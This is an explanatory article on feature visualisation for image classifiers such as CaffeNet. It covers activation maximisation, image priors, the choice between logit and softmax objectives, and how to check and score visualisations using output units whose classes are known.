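# Testing feature visualisation on output units with known classes before using it on hidden units

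## Classifiers, output units, hidden units and activation maximisation

Feature visualisation is a way to study what the parts of a neural network respond to. A researcher picks one unit of a trained network, meaning one of the numbers the network computes from its input, and searches for an image that makes this number large. The researcher then interprets the image as a picture of what the unit detects. Researchers are mostly interested in units deep inside a network, whose purpose nobody specified, but they can't check the picture if they don't know what the unit does. In the last layer of an image classifier, however, each unit belongs to one named class, so researchers can test a visualisation method there before relying on it elsewhere.

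### The layers of a classifier

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs one score for each category on a fixed list. CaffeNet, a slightly altered version of AlexNet, is a convenient example because much of the research on feature visualisation used it. It was trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes such as "ostrich", "bell pepper" and "grocery store". Its input is an image of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers.

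The network computes the scores from those numbers in eight layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and, in every layer but the last, replaces a negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights, about 60 million of them in AlexNet, so that the score of the correct class rises relative to the others.

The first five layers are convolutional. Each unit in these layers takes input from only a small window of the previous layer. The network applies the same weights at every position of the window, so one set of weights produces a map of responses, called a channel. The fifth layer, conv5, has 256 channels of 13 by 13 values each. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) displayed these channels as 256 small grey images that changed live with the input from a webcam. To treat a channel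 as a single unit, researchers sum or average its values over all positions.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect its value. In the first layer it is a small patch. A second-layer unit takes input from several neighbouring first-layer units, so its receptive field covers all of their patches, and the fields keep growing with each layer. The last three layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, are fully connected. Each of their units takes input from every value in the layer before, so its receptive field is the whole image. A picture for an early unit is therefore a small swatch of texture or edge, while a picture for a late unit can contain an entire scene.

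In CaffeNet, fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each and fc8 has 1,000, one per class. The copy that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, worked with left the correct class out of its five highest-scoring classes for 20.1% of test images. These 1,000 are the output units. The raw value of an output unit is its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

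p_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

Here a_i is the logit of class i and the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and logits of 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the second and third logits to 0 would raise the first probability to 0.91 without changing the first logit. This is the usual argument for maximising the logit rather than the probability.

All units between the input and fc8 are hidden units. Training also adjusts their weights, but only to improve the output, and there are no labels for what each hidden unit should respond to. Some still develop a role that people can name. One conv5 channel that Yosinski and colleagues examined responded to human faces and to the faces of a cat and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces. They suggest that such detectors arise because faces provide partial information that is useful for the later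 classification.

### The search

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write the task as an optimisation problem:

x* = argmax_x [ a(x) − R(x) ]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the chosen unit's value when the network receives x, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as x looks less like a photograph. The image x* maximises a(x) − R(x), with the network's weights held fixed. Finding x* is called activation maximisation, and feature visualisation is the practice of interpreting x* as a description of the unit.

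Nobody can try every image, so the search proceeds by gradient ascent. For each of the 154,587 input numbers there is a derivative that gives the change in a(x) for a slight increase in that number. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies derivatives for the weights during training, supplies these as well, all in one backward pass. Each step then moves the image a little way uphill:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t − ε₂ ∂R(x_t)/∂x_t

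The step sizes ε₁ and ε₂ are small numbers that the researcher chooses by trial.

Suppose the chosen unit is the fc8 unit for "bell pepper". The program starts with an image of random pixel values, passes it through CaffeNet and reads the "bell pepper" logit. It then passes derivatives back from the logit to the pixels to find which changes would raise the logit, such as slightly more green at one point and slightly less blue at another. It changes all the pixels at once by a small amount in those directions, corrects the image for the penalty R, and feeds the new image in. It repeats this process until the logit reaches a set threshold or for a set number of steps. One schedule in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* has 490 steps in five phases.

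Instead of using a penalty, Yosinski and colleagues applied an operation r after each uphill step, so that x becomes r(x + η ∂a/∂x), where η is the step size and r might be a slight blur. This common variant is more general, because some useful operations do not correspond to the gradient of any penalty. Both methods find only a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, so a different starting image may give a different result.

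### Search without a prior

Without R, the procedure still raises the logit. In the 2019 survey's example for "bell pepper", the resulting image strongly activates the unit and CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise, meaning colour that changes abruptly from one pixel to the next.

One reason is that training covered only photographs, which are a tiny share of all possible 227 by 227 images, and nothing in training kept the "bell pepper" logit low on the rest. A second reason is that, near any given image, the logit is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the weight on value k is g_k, then shifting every value by a small amount δ in the direction that increases the logit raises it by δ Σ|g_k|, a sum of 154,587 terms. Shifts too faint to see can therefore add up to a large rise without forming a recognisable picture. Yosinski and colleagues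 take this second explanation, the local linearity of networks, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy.

It is less clear why the noise has such a high frequency. Two groups have proposed explanations, but both call the question unsettled. Yosinski and colleagues base their hypothesis on the first layer, where filters for coarse edges had an average activation of 90 and filters for fine edges had an average of 5.4. For later units to use both kinds of information, their weights on the fine filters probably have to be larger, and those larger weights would amplify fine detail in the backward pass. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point instead to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

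Gradients alone cannot explain why meaningless images score highly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, also produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps those that score best, without computing a gradient. When each pixel mutated independently, the result looked like static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59%, but for 45 classes the network gave such static a probability of at least 99%. When the algorithm instead mutated a compact formula that generates the image, which favours regular patterns, median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Softmax alone does not force this confidence. Although its probabilities must add up to one even when the image contains none of the classes, Yosinski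 and colleagues found that no class received a high probability for an ordinary webcam view of a person.

The patterned images contained features of their target classes. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Because the search only had to raise one class score, it could produce the features that separate that class from the other 999 and omit the rest of the object. Repetition also helped, as confidence often fell a little when the researchers removed extra copies of a repeated element. Some of the images also scored at least 99.99% on a second network that was not used in the search, so the weakness was not limited to one set of weights. Retraining did not remove the weakness in networks that read handwritten digits, because they learned to reject the old images but evolution then produced new ones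 that fooled them.

The same search can start from a photograph instead of static and target a wrong class. It then tends to produce an adversarial example, such as a picture that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels "ostrich". The noise produced by starting from static does activate the unit, as the search requires, but it gives a person no idea of what the unit does when the input is a photograph.

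### Image priors

The remedy is to keep the search among images that look natural. Any constraint that does this is called an image prior. The name comes from a probabilistic reading of the objective, which the 2019 survey sets out. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting image x in the world and p(y|x) the probability that the network gives to class y given x. Maximising log p(y|x) + log p(x) then favours an image that is both a clear example of the class and plausible, and R corresponds to −log p(x). Omitting R amounts to treating all images as equally likely.

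Smoothness penalties are the simplest family. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so static gets a large penalty and an even surface almost none. Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect but also removes real edges, which total variation tends to preserve. Researchers often add a penalty on the squared size of the pixel values, which corresponds to a Gaussian p(x) and limits extreme colours. Yosinski and colleagues combined this kind of penalty with blurring and two rules that set unimportant pixels to zero. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four because they showed different things, with some showing fine texture and others only the outlines of important regions.

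With random jitter, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step. Noise patterns that depend on exact pixel positions lose their effect when the image shifts, but the shape of a pepper does not, so after many steps mostly shapes remain. In one version, the program optimises randomly placed windows of 227 by 227 pixels on a canvas of 272 by 272. It is somewhat unclear how much jitter helps. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues found that adding jitter to total variation did not improve their pictures.

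Both families control local detail but do little to make the parts of an image fit together, so a "bell pepper" picture may show several pieces of pepper scattered over the frame. A learned generator, which is a second network trained to produce realistic images, addresses this problem. The search adjusts the generator's input code instead of the pixels, as in a method that Nguyen and others published in 2016. The results look far more like photographs, though Olah and colleagues note that it may be unclear which features came from the generator and which from the network under study.

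All three families remain in use. *SALVE* (2025) visualises features that an auxiliary network extracts from a classifier's hidden layers. It starts from noise, penalises large pixel values and total variation, and applies random transformations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that the plain search still often yields high-frequency artefacts, and uses random rotation, scaling and cropping. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) discusses methods that take their prior from diffusion models, the type of network used in many image generators, and cautions that hand-designed priors may introduce their own biases.

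### Hidden units first, class outputs second

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They applied it to hidden units rather than output units, in networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. Instead of using a penalty R, they rescaled the image after every step to the average magnitude of the training examples. To their surprise, nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern for a given unit, but not when they used patches of 20 by 20 pixels instead of 12 by 12. They compared the method with two others by eye because they had no objective measure.

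Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the class outputs of an ImageNet classifier, starting from a blank image and penalising the image's squared norm. They noted that with supervised training, one knows in advance which unit stands for which class. In earlier work on a network trained without labels, researchers had needed a separate set of annotated images to find the unit for a given class.

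A hidden unit has no known class against which to check its picture, as one fc6 unit in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* illustrates. Its picture resembled a turtle wearing goggles, and the search produced much the same picture even when it started from images made of human faces or cars. Someone who had only the picture might well have labelled the unit "turtle", but the real images that activated it most included scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks as well as turtles. The researchers considered that the unit might respond to things underwater, or to a round outline like that of goggles, or that it might mean little without the units around it. Two further techniques, which mark the pixels responsible for a unit's value, did not settle the question. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* warns of an "illusion of interpretability" in such cases, because a clear picture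 gives the impression of understanding whether or not that understanding is right. For the "bell pepper" unit in fc8, a researcher already has the label and some 1,300 training photographs of peppers, and can see at once that something has gone wrong if the picture shows something else.

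## What is known about an output unit and what is not

A researcher knows that the fc8 unit for the class "bell pepper" was trained to identify bell peppers, but not yet how well it does this, or whether its value depends on the peppers' shape, their shine or the cutting board underneath them.

### The label, the behaviour and the features

Each training photograph has one label, y, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to class y. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit a_i is p_i − 1 when the label is i and p_i otherwise. Each training step therefore pushes a_i up on photographs labelled i and down on all others. The known role of an output unit is the class i that training assigned to it in this way, which anyone can look up in the list of classes without running the network.

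Finding out how the unit behaves requires running test images through the network and recording the unit's values. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) compared three copies of CaffeNet, trained on 100%, 25% and 10% of the ImageNet training photographs. The output units had the same known roles in all three copies, but the copies classified 57.4%, 31.5% and 20.2% of new photographs correctly, respectively. The two weaker copies had classified all of their own training photographs correctly. The pictures synthesised for the weaker copies looked worse but were still recognisable.

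Even in a well-trained network, an output unit can respond strongly to images outside its labelled class. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues report that the "ostrich" unit also has high values for leopards and lizards. From 50,000 test images, with at least 50 per class, they took the nine that most activated each output unit, and usually at least one of the nine belonged to another class.

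A unit's label and accuracy do not show which visual features it uses. A unit could identify every lawn mower in a test set by the engine, the handle or the mown grass, and its accuracy would be the same in each case as long as the three always appear together. Feature visualisation is meant to show which features the unit uses. The output-unit check compares the resulting picture, which is evidence about features, with the label, which records only what the unit was trained to detect. If the picture contains something unexpected, either the method has gone wrong or the network depends on something the label does not cover.

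### Context in class pictures

The "lawn mower" picture that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues produced contains grass. They argue that this is better evidence than a photograph of a mower on a lawn, which does not show whether the unit responds to the grass. The search built the image from scratch to raise the unit's value, so the grass probably helps raise it. *Feature Visualization* argues more generally that the search can separate what causes a unit's value from what merely accompanies the cause.

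The argument is weaker for this picture than it first appears, because the search used a generator trained on ImageNet photographs. If the mowers in those photographs usually stand on lawns, the generator may add a lawn to anything that resembles a mower even if grass doesn't affect the logit, so the picture alone can't show whether it does.

A better-known case is *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog in which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) showed pictures for the class "dumbbell" from one of their own classifiers. The dumbbells in the pictures had a weightlifter's muscular arms attached. The image prior was much weaker than a generator, requiring only that the image have statistics similar to those of natural images, for example that neighbouring pixels be correlated. This prior favours smooth surfaces but contains no information about arms, so the arms very likely came from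 the classifier.

Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had not fully isolated the dumbbell from its surroundings, and suggested that it may never have been trained on a picture of one without an arm. If so, the unit was doing what training rewarded, since relying on the arm would not have reduced accuracy on those photographs. This explanation remains a guess, because the post includes no count of training photographs with and without arms, and no test of the classifier on dumbbells lying on a floor.

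The 2019 survey describes a test of this kind on a network that writes captions for images. Researchers searched for images that would make the network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced pictures of branches and trees without any birds, which could easily have been a failure of the search. The researchers then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and erased the bird. The caption still mentioned a bird. This is only one photograph, but it supports the view that the odd pictures had exposed a real dependence on branches. It would similarly help to remove the grass from photographs of lawn mowers and measure how far the lawn mower logit falls.

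Similarly, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, when Nguyen and colleagues started the search for the "fishing reel" unit from a photograph of a fish on grass, it added more fish instead of reels. The prior consisted of total variation and jitter, so it had no information about fish. Some training photographs of the class show reels next to a catch, so fish are a plausible cue for the class, though the starting image also favoured them.

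In these cases the network had finished training, but a unit's features can also change during training while its known role stays the same. The "swimming trunks" unit in CaffeNet is an example. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues saved a copy of the network every 10,000 training steps and made pictures for each copy. Early pictures for the unit showed people against a blue ocean, and by around 300,000 steps they had gradually changed to show the garment. The researchers used the same generator throughout, so the generator alone cannot account for the change. The most likely explanation is that the network first relied on the setting, which is large and easy to detect, and later on the clothing. A researcher who had seen only an early picture might have blamed the method for failing to draw trunks. However, the evidence is only what people saw in a video of one unit's pictures, and the early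 copies gave blurry pictures in general.

### Facets of a class

The photographs in a single class can also look very different from one another. Those labelled "grocery store" include rows of fruit, a cashier at work and a shopfront seen from the car park. Visibly different kinds of image that activate the same unit are called facets. A search that starts from noise does not specify a facet, so one part of a "bell pepper" image may develop towards a green pepper while another part develops towards a red one. Multifaceted feature visualisation, the method that Nguyen and colleagues introduced, aims to give each facet its own picture. For an output unit, it works as follows:

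1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 values in fc7 for each.
2. Compress each set of values to 50 numbers by principal component analysis, then to two by t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which groups points around ten centres.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel.
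5. Start activation maximisation from this blurred average instead of from noise.

The average supplies a rough layout of colours, and the search fills in the detail. For "bell pepper", the method produced a single red pepper on a white background, several yellow peppers, and green peppers still on the plant. The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, and they note that nobody yet knows how to determine the true number of facets.

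For two of the "grocery store" pictures, CaffeNet gave its highest probability to another class, "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other, and ranked "grocery store" second. A researcher who scored the method by the classifier's first choice would count both pictures as failures. But real photographs in this class show rows of apples or artichokes, and the network gives a high probability to both the shop and the produce for those too. The pictures therefore agree with the training photographs, and the problem is mainly that the labelling scheme allows only one class per photograph.

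The method contributed to this result. The starting image already contained the colours of a fruit display, and the search raised the "grocery store" logit without penalising a rise in "fig". Nguyen and colleagues expect that a search with no image prior would have put "grocery store" first, because meaningless images can easily steer a network to any class. A test that requires the target class to rank first would therefore accept a patch of noise but reject a clear picture of figs on display.

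The failure with stuffed peppers is harder to explain. They formed their own cluster among the "bell pepper" photographs, but a search that started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced what looked like a whole one. The researchers give three possible reasons. Whole and stuffed peppers share their colour and shiny skin, so the starting image may not have been distinctive enough to keep the search from moving towards a whole pepper. Whole peppers are also far more common in the training photographs, so the search may reach them more easily from almost any starting image. Both of these would be limitations of the method. Finally, the network may never have learned to connect the stuffing with the class, in which case the missing facet would reflect the network itself.

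The researchers clustered the test images that most activated the "ostrich" unit and found that some clusters were made up mostly of other animals. When the search started from the average of a cluster of mainly wild dogs, cows and giraffes, it still produced ostriches. This is reassuring because it shows that the method does not simply reproduce its starting image. However, the resulting picture matched the unit's label but left out its measured response to other animals.

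Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also retrained a network on split classes to test whether variety within a class explains why some pictures show only patches of fur or the edge of a bus.

### Why a logit has meaning only relative to other logits

The pictures of figs scored highly because the search maximised one logit and ignored the rest. The training loss, by contrast, depends on probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose an image gives a logit of 12 for "hartebeest" and 11 for "impala", two African antelopes. Ignoring the other 998 classes, softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If a change to the image adds 5 to both logits, the probabilities stay the same, but activation maximisation would count the change as a gain of 5 for "hartebeest".

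The amount added to the logits can differ from image to image without changing the probabilities, provided that it is the same for all classes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked this numerically with random logit weights for ten classes and 1,000 random hidden states, rewriting the weights in 100 ways that each included a shift common to all classes. The largest difference in any probability was 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

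Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, drew out the consequence for methods that use gradients. Take any function g of the image and add it to every logit:

ã_i(x) = a_i(x) + g(x)

The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every image, so it has the same training loss. But the gradient of each logit has changed by the gradient of g, and g can be any function. If g were large for images with a checkerboard in the corner, activation maximisation could draw a checkerboard for every class, even though checkerboards would have no effect on classification. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

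Anyone with access to the weights can build such a network in practice. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered so that all its logits depend strongly on the values at one corner of its last pooling layer, while its class probabilities stay the same. The paper is about attribution, which marks the parts of a given photograph that contribute to a class score, but activation maximisation follows gradients of the same logits.

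Training does not control the common shift, so it can matter even in a network that nobody has tampered with. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) used a generator to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's logits, then added the same constant to every logit. With a classifier trained to resist adversarial images, the shift mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction and affected shape only slightly. Part of the rise in a logit during a search may therefore come from something like contrast, which favours no class.

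Class pictures from ordinary networks resemble their classes, which needs explaining if logit gradients could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret assume that all classes are equally common, so that a classifier's logits also define a probability for images within each class, with p(x|i) proportional to exp(a_i(x)). They suggest that ordinary training happens to bring this implicit model close to the real distribution of photographs, which would explain the resemblance. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term in the loss that improves the match. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, while accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. Making the match worse made the gradients less structured and less useful as explanations.

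On this account, maximising a logit finds a highly probable member of the class under the implicit model. For the hartebeest logit, the result may well be a recognisable hartebeest, but it does not necessarily show how the network distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that such pictures may be of limited use for understanding a classifier's decisions.

### Logit, softmax and log-softmax

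A search for an output unit can maximise the logit a_i, the probability p_i or the logarithm of the probability. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) compares the derivatives, which in the notation used here are:

- Logit: ∂a_i/∂x
- Softmax: ∂p_i/∂x = p_i (∂a_i/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂a_j/∂x)
- Log-softmax: ∂log p_i/∂x = ∂a_i/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂a_j/∂x

The sum is an average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by their current probabilities. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit adds the gradient of g to both the first term and the average, so the two cancel. The derivative of the logit doesn't include this average, so the gradient of g remains.

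For the two antelopes, hartebeest (H) and impala (I), the log-softmax derivative is 0.27 (∂a_H/∂x − ∂a_I/∂x). A tan coat or a grassy plain that raises both logits equally adds nothing to this derivative, so only features that favour the hartebeest remain. Maximising log-softmax or softmax therefore moves the search towards pictures specific to one class, while maximising the logit alone does not.

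Of the two probability objectives, log-softmax is easier for a search to use. The softmax derivative equals the log-softmax derivative multiplied by p_i. In a noise image where 1,000 classes have roughly equal probability, p_i is about 0.001, so the softmax gradient is about a thousand times smaller than the log-softmax gradient and the search barely moves. Log-softmax is also the term needed for the probabilistic reading of activation maximisation. Both gradients shrink towards zero once the target class has nearly all the probability, and from then on only the image prior has much effect.

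For years, researchers preferred to maximise a class's logit rather than its probability. Simonyan and colleagues did so for the usual reason, that a search can raise the probability merely by suppressing other classes. They also tried maximising the probability, but the resulting images looked poor. *Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits, but it mentions another possible reason, that softmax is harder to optimise.

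*Plug & Play Generative Networks* favours that second reason and recommends log-softmax, which worked well in its experiments, but in *Feature Visualization* a logarithmic form of the objective seemed no better than the raw probability. The image priors may explain the disagreement. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* used a learned generator, and *Feature Visualization* notes that a very strong learned prior can make probabilities a sound objective. A strong prior limits the search to lowering the rival logits with changes that still look natural, whereas a weak one also allows patterns that mean nothing to a person.

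### Look-alike classes

The choice of objective matters most when two classes look alike. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues examined pictures made by maximising the logit of each CaffeNet output unit and found many pairs that were hard to tell apart, including hartebeest and impala, and baboon and macaque. To check whether the method caused the resemblance, they compared the pictures with the four training photographs that most activated each unit. In both, the impala had longer horns and a yellower coat than the hartebeest, and the bullfrog often had darker, rougher skin than the tree frog. Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both. The resemblance therefore seems to come from the classes themselves, at least for these pairs.

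The 2019 survey notes that an image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit can also raise the "impala" logit, sometimes to a higher value, and so may not show what is distinctive about the "hartebeest" unit. Besides using softmax or log-softmax, it suggests maximising one logit while minimising the other. The difference between the logits, a_H − a_I, equals log(p_H/p_I), so adding the same amount to both logits does not change it.

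There is little direct evidence of what such class-specific pictures look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried maximising softmax probabilities and obtained distinctive patterns for the two elephants, but they did not publish the images and said that interpreting them would take more work. Attribution studies report a comparable effect on photographs. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), the maps for similar classes, such as dog breeds or kinds of elephant, looked much the same when computed from logits but rather different when computed from probabilities. In an example from *Score-CAM* (2019), a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the map for "cat" covered both animals when the method used logits but only the cat when it used softmax. Both methods start from a real photograph, so their results show that softmax separates classes better, but not that a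 search from noise would produce anything recognisable.

The pictures for the 15 classes on which CaffeNet was least accurate looked as good as those for the 15 on which it was most accurate. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to confusion between near-duplicate classes such as "tiger cat" and "tiger", or "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A clear picture of sunglasses fits either of the last two labels. Similarly, a person who sees an elephant in a logit picture can confirm only that the unit belongs to some kind of elephant.

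## How the check on output units is run and scored

The check on output units can consist of just looking at the pictures. *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018) began with the output units of a network that classifies handwritten digits, where each unit's picture should match its labelled digit. The unconstrained search produced noise. When the researchers penalised large pixel values and averaged several samples, they could read light patches as evidence for a digit and dark patches as evidence against it. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) also uses the last layer of an ImageNet classifier for its tests.

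People can tell noise from a digit by eye, but comparing two methods that both work fairly well requires a score, and the scores in use can give very different results.

### The procedure

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, acknowledge that feature visualisation still lacks clearly defined metrics, and there is no standard protocol for the check either. A careful version would go as follows:

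1. Draw the output units at random, for example 50 of the 1,000 in CaffeNet, or use all of them. A gallery of the best pictures reveals little about the typical one.
2. Fix the objective, the image prior, the step sizes and the number of steps before making any picture for these units. If the settings need tuning, tune them on other units.
3. Make several pictures per unit from different random starts, and keep the failures.
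4. Have people or a separate model score every picture against the class, without telling them the class or the method. Include real photographs of the same classes, because even those don't get a perfect score.

Testing more units is more useful than using more pictures per unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) similarly found, after a pilot with 80 features inside image models and ten trials per feature, that the number of features mattered more than the number of repetitions for a stable estimate.

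### The generator-based method

The best-known early case is the generator-based method of 2016, from *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Nguyen and colleagues searched for a code y, which a generator G turns into an image:

y* = argmax_y [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

Here a is the value of the chosen unit, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large codes. The code has 4,096 numbers, one for each unit in CaffeNet's fc6 layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox, two of Nguyen's co-authors, had already trained G to reconstruct photographs from their fc6 values. They trained it to match the original's pixels and its features in CaffeNet, and to produce images that another network, trained to tell reconstructions from photographs, would classify as photographs.

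The search works as it does with pixels, except that backpropagation continues past the image and through G to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

An unrestricted search could pick code values that no photograph produces, and G was not trained on such values. Two restrictions limit this. The penalty, with λ = 0.005, keeps the code small. The researchers also clipped each code value to between 0 and 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the matching fc6 unit across validation photographs run through CaffeNet. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 units never have negative values. Nguyen and colleagues describe the clipping as a primitive prior on codes and say that it improved the images substantially.

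They also compared generators trained to reverse different layers. Codes for convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, probably because each number in such a code affects only a small region of the image and nothing in the search determines whether the image contains one robin or four. Codes for fully connected layers gave coherent objects, and fc6 worked best.

For CaffeNet's own output units, the pictures showed recognisable objects, such as a single table lamp in the centre of the frame. The method also worked well on an AlexNet trained on 2.5 million MIT Places photographs of scenes in 205 categories, although the generator G had been trained only on ImageNet. The pictures were decent but less sharp for a network trained on UCF-101, a set of 13,320 videos of 101 human actions, possibly because the network was a heavily modified CaffeNet or because its training frames showed people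 in action rather than single objects. Quality also fell for GoogLeNet and further for ResNet-50, two more accurate ImageNet classifiers whose designs differ more from CaffeNet's. A weak picture can therefore result from a poor match between the generator and the network, even when the unit detects its class accurately.

Nguyen and colleagues judged all of this by eye. They thought human interpretability could not be measured rigorously, but argued that work on better pictures should continue. Their results therefore demonstrate the method on many output units but give no success rate for later methods to beat. How much of each picture comes from the generator is a separate problem.

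### Scoring by the network under study

The simplest score is the share of images that the network itself assigns to the target class. This score is largely circular because the search changed each image until the target unit, such as "bell pepper", had a high value. A high value afterwards shows only that the search worked.

Two recent papers show how little this score means. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) produced images that look random but get almost perfect classification scores. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes images altered so that a classifier stays confident while the recognisable content fades. At the strongest alteration, the classifier still assigned every image to its original class, but CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, recognised only 33% of the ImageNet images, with 10% expected by chance. With random noise of the same strength, CLIP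 recognised 61%, so the alterations removed more visible content than the noise did.

A low score is more informative, but it does not always mean the picture is bad. A search that maximises only the target class's logit can raise another class's logit even more. This is why the network classified the clear pictures of fruit displays as "fig" instead of "grocery store".

### Scoring by people

The most direct test is to show people the pictures without labels and ask what they see. Suppose 50 pictures come from 50 randomly drawn units, and a person picks the class of each from five options. With 40 correct answers the score is 80%, against 20% for guessing. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the result is clearly above chance, but the method's true rate could plausibly be 70% or 85%.

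Some of the 40 answers may be lucky guesses. If people either recognise a picture or guess evenly among the five options, the share they recognise is (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 75%.

The interval also assumes that the 50 answers are independent. They would not be if the pictures came from ten units with five pictures each, because an easy class would add five correct answers at once. If answers for the same unit had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 answers would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 56% to 93%.

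The choice of options can change the score more than the choice of method. A picture with nothing but feathers is enough to pick "ostrich" from a list that also contains "school bus", "volcano", "bell pepper" and "sofa". It is not enough if the other options are "bustard", "crane", "flamingo" and "hen". Suppose that 15 of the 50 pictures show the exact class, 30 show only the general kind of thing, and 5 show nothing recognisable:

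| Pictures | Number | Correct with unrelated options | Correct with look-alike options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the exact class | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Show only the general kind | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Show nothing recognisable | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 46 (92%) | 22 (44%) |

The same pictures score 92% when the answer options are unrelated and 44% when they are look-alikes. With unrelated options, people only have to recognise a bird, whereas look-alikes require them to recognise an ostrich in particular. A study should report which kind it used, and preferably use both. If it uses look-alikes, it must also report the score for real photographs. Most people can't tell an Indian elephant from an African one even in a photograph, so a visualisation method should not lose marks for that.

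Even the assumed chance level can be wrong. Colin and colleagues examined a common test in which people see images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information, so people should have scored 50%. Instead, people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials for features of a ResNet-50 and 53.6% over 1,840 trials for features of a ViT-B/32, because they could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer. Using these scores as baselines reverses a published comparison. ResNet-50 had scored higher, at 83% to ViT-B/32's 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above its own baseline.

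Free naming avoids both problems because it gives people no options to choose from. It is harder to score, because someone who should not know which method made the picture has to decide whether "bird" counts as correct for "ostrich". Asking people how sure they are is not a substitute. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about the features of a model called DINOv2, but their descriptions of those features agreed least with one another.

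### Scoring by a second model or by distance to photographs

A second classifier is cheaper than a panel of people and, unlike the network under study, was not used in the search. Preferably, it should also differ in design and training data, because *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* found that some meaningless images that fool one network also fool another. CLIP is now a common choice. The researcher writes each class name into sentences such as "a photo of a bell pepper", and CLIP turns the sentences and the picture into lists of numbers. CLIP's answer is the class whose sentences have the numbers closest to the picture's. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as options, chance accuracy is 0.1% and the test includes every look-alike class in ImageNet.

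Whether CLIP provides an independent check depends on the method being tested. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce an image that activates the chosen unit. Stable Diffusion encodes the prompt with CLIP's text encoder, so a good CLIP score for the image would be weaker evidence than usual.

Distance to real images is a separate measure, usually scored with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the mean and spread of the features that a network computes for generated pictures and for photographs. A low FID means that the two sets are similar overall, but individual pictures may still show the wrong class. The score also depends on which network supplies the features.

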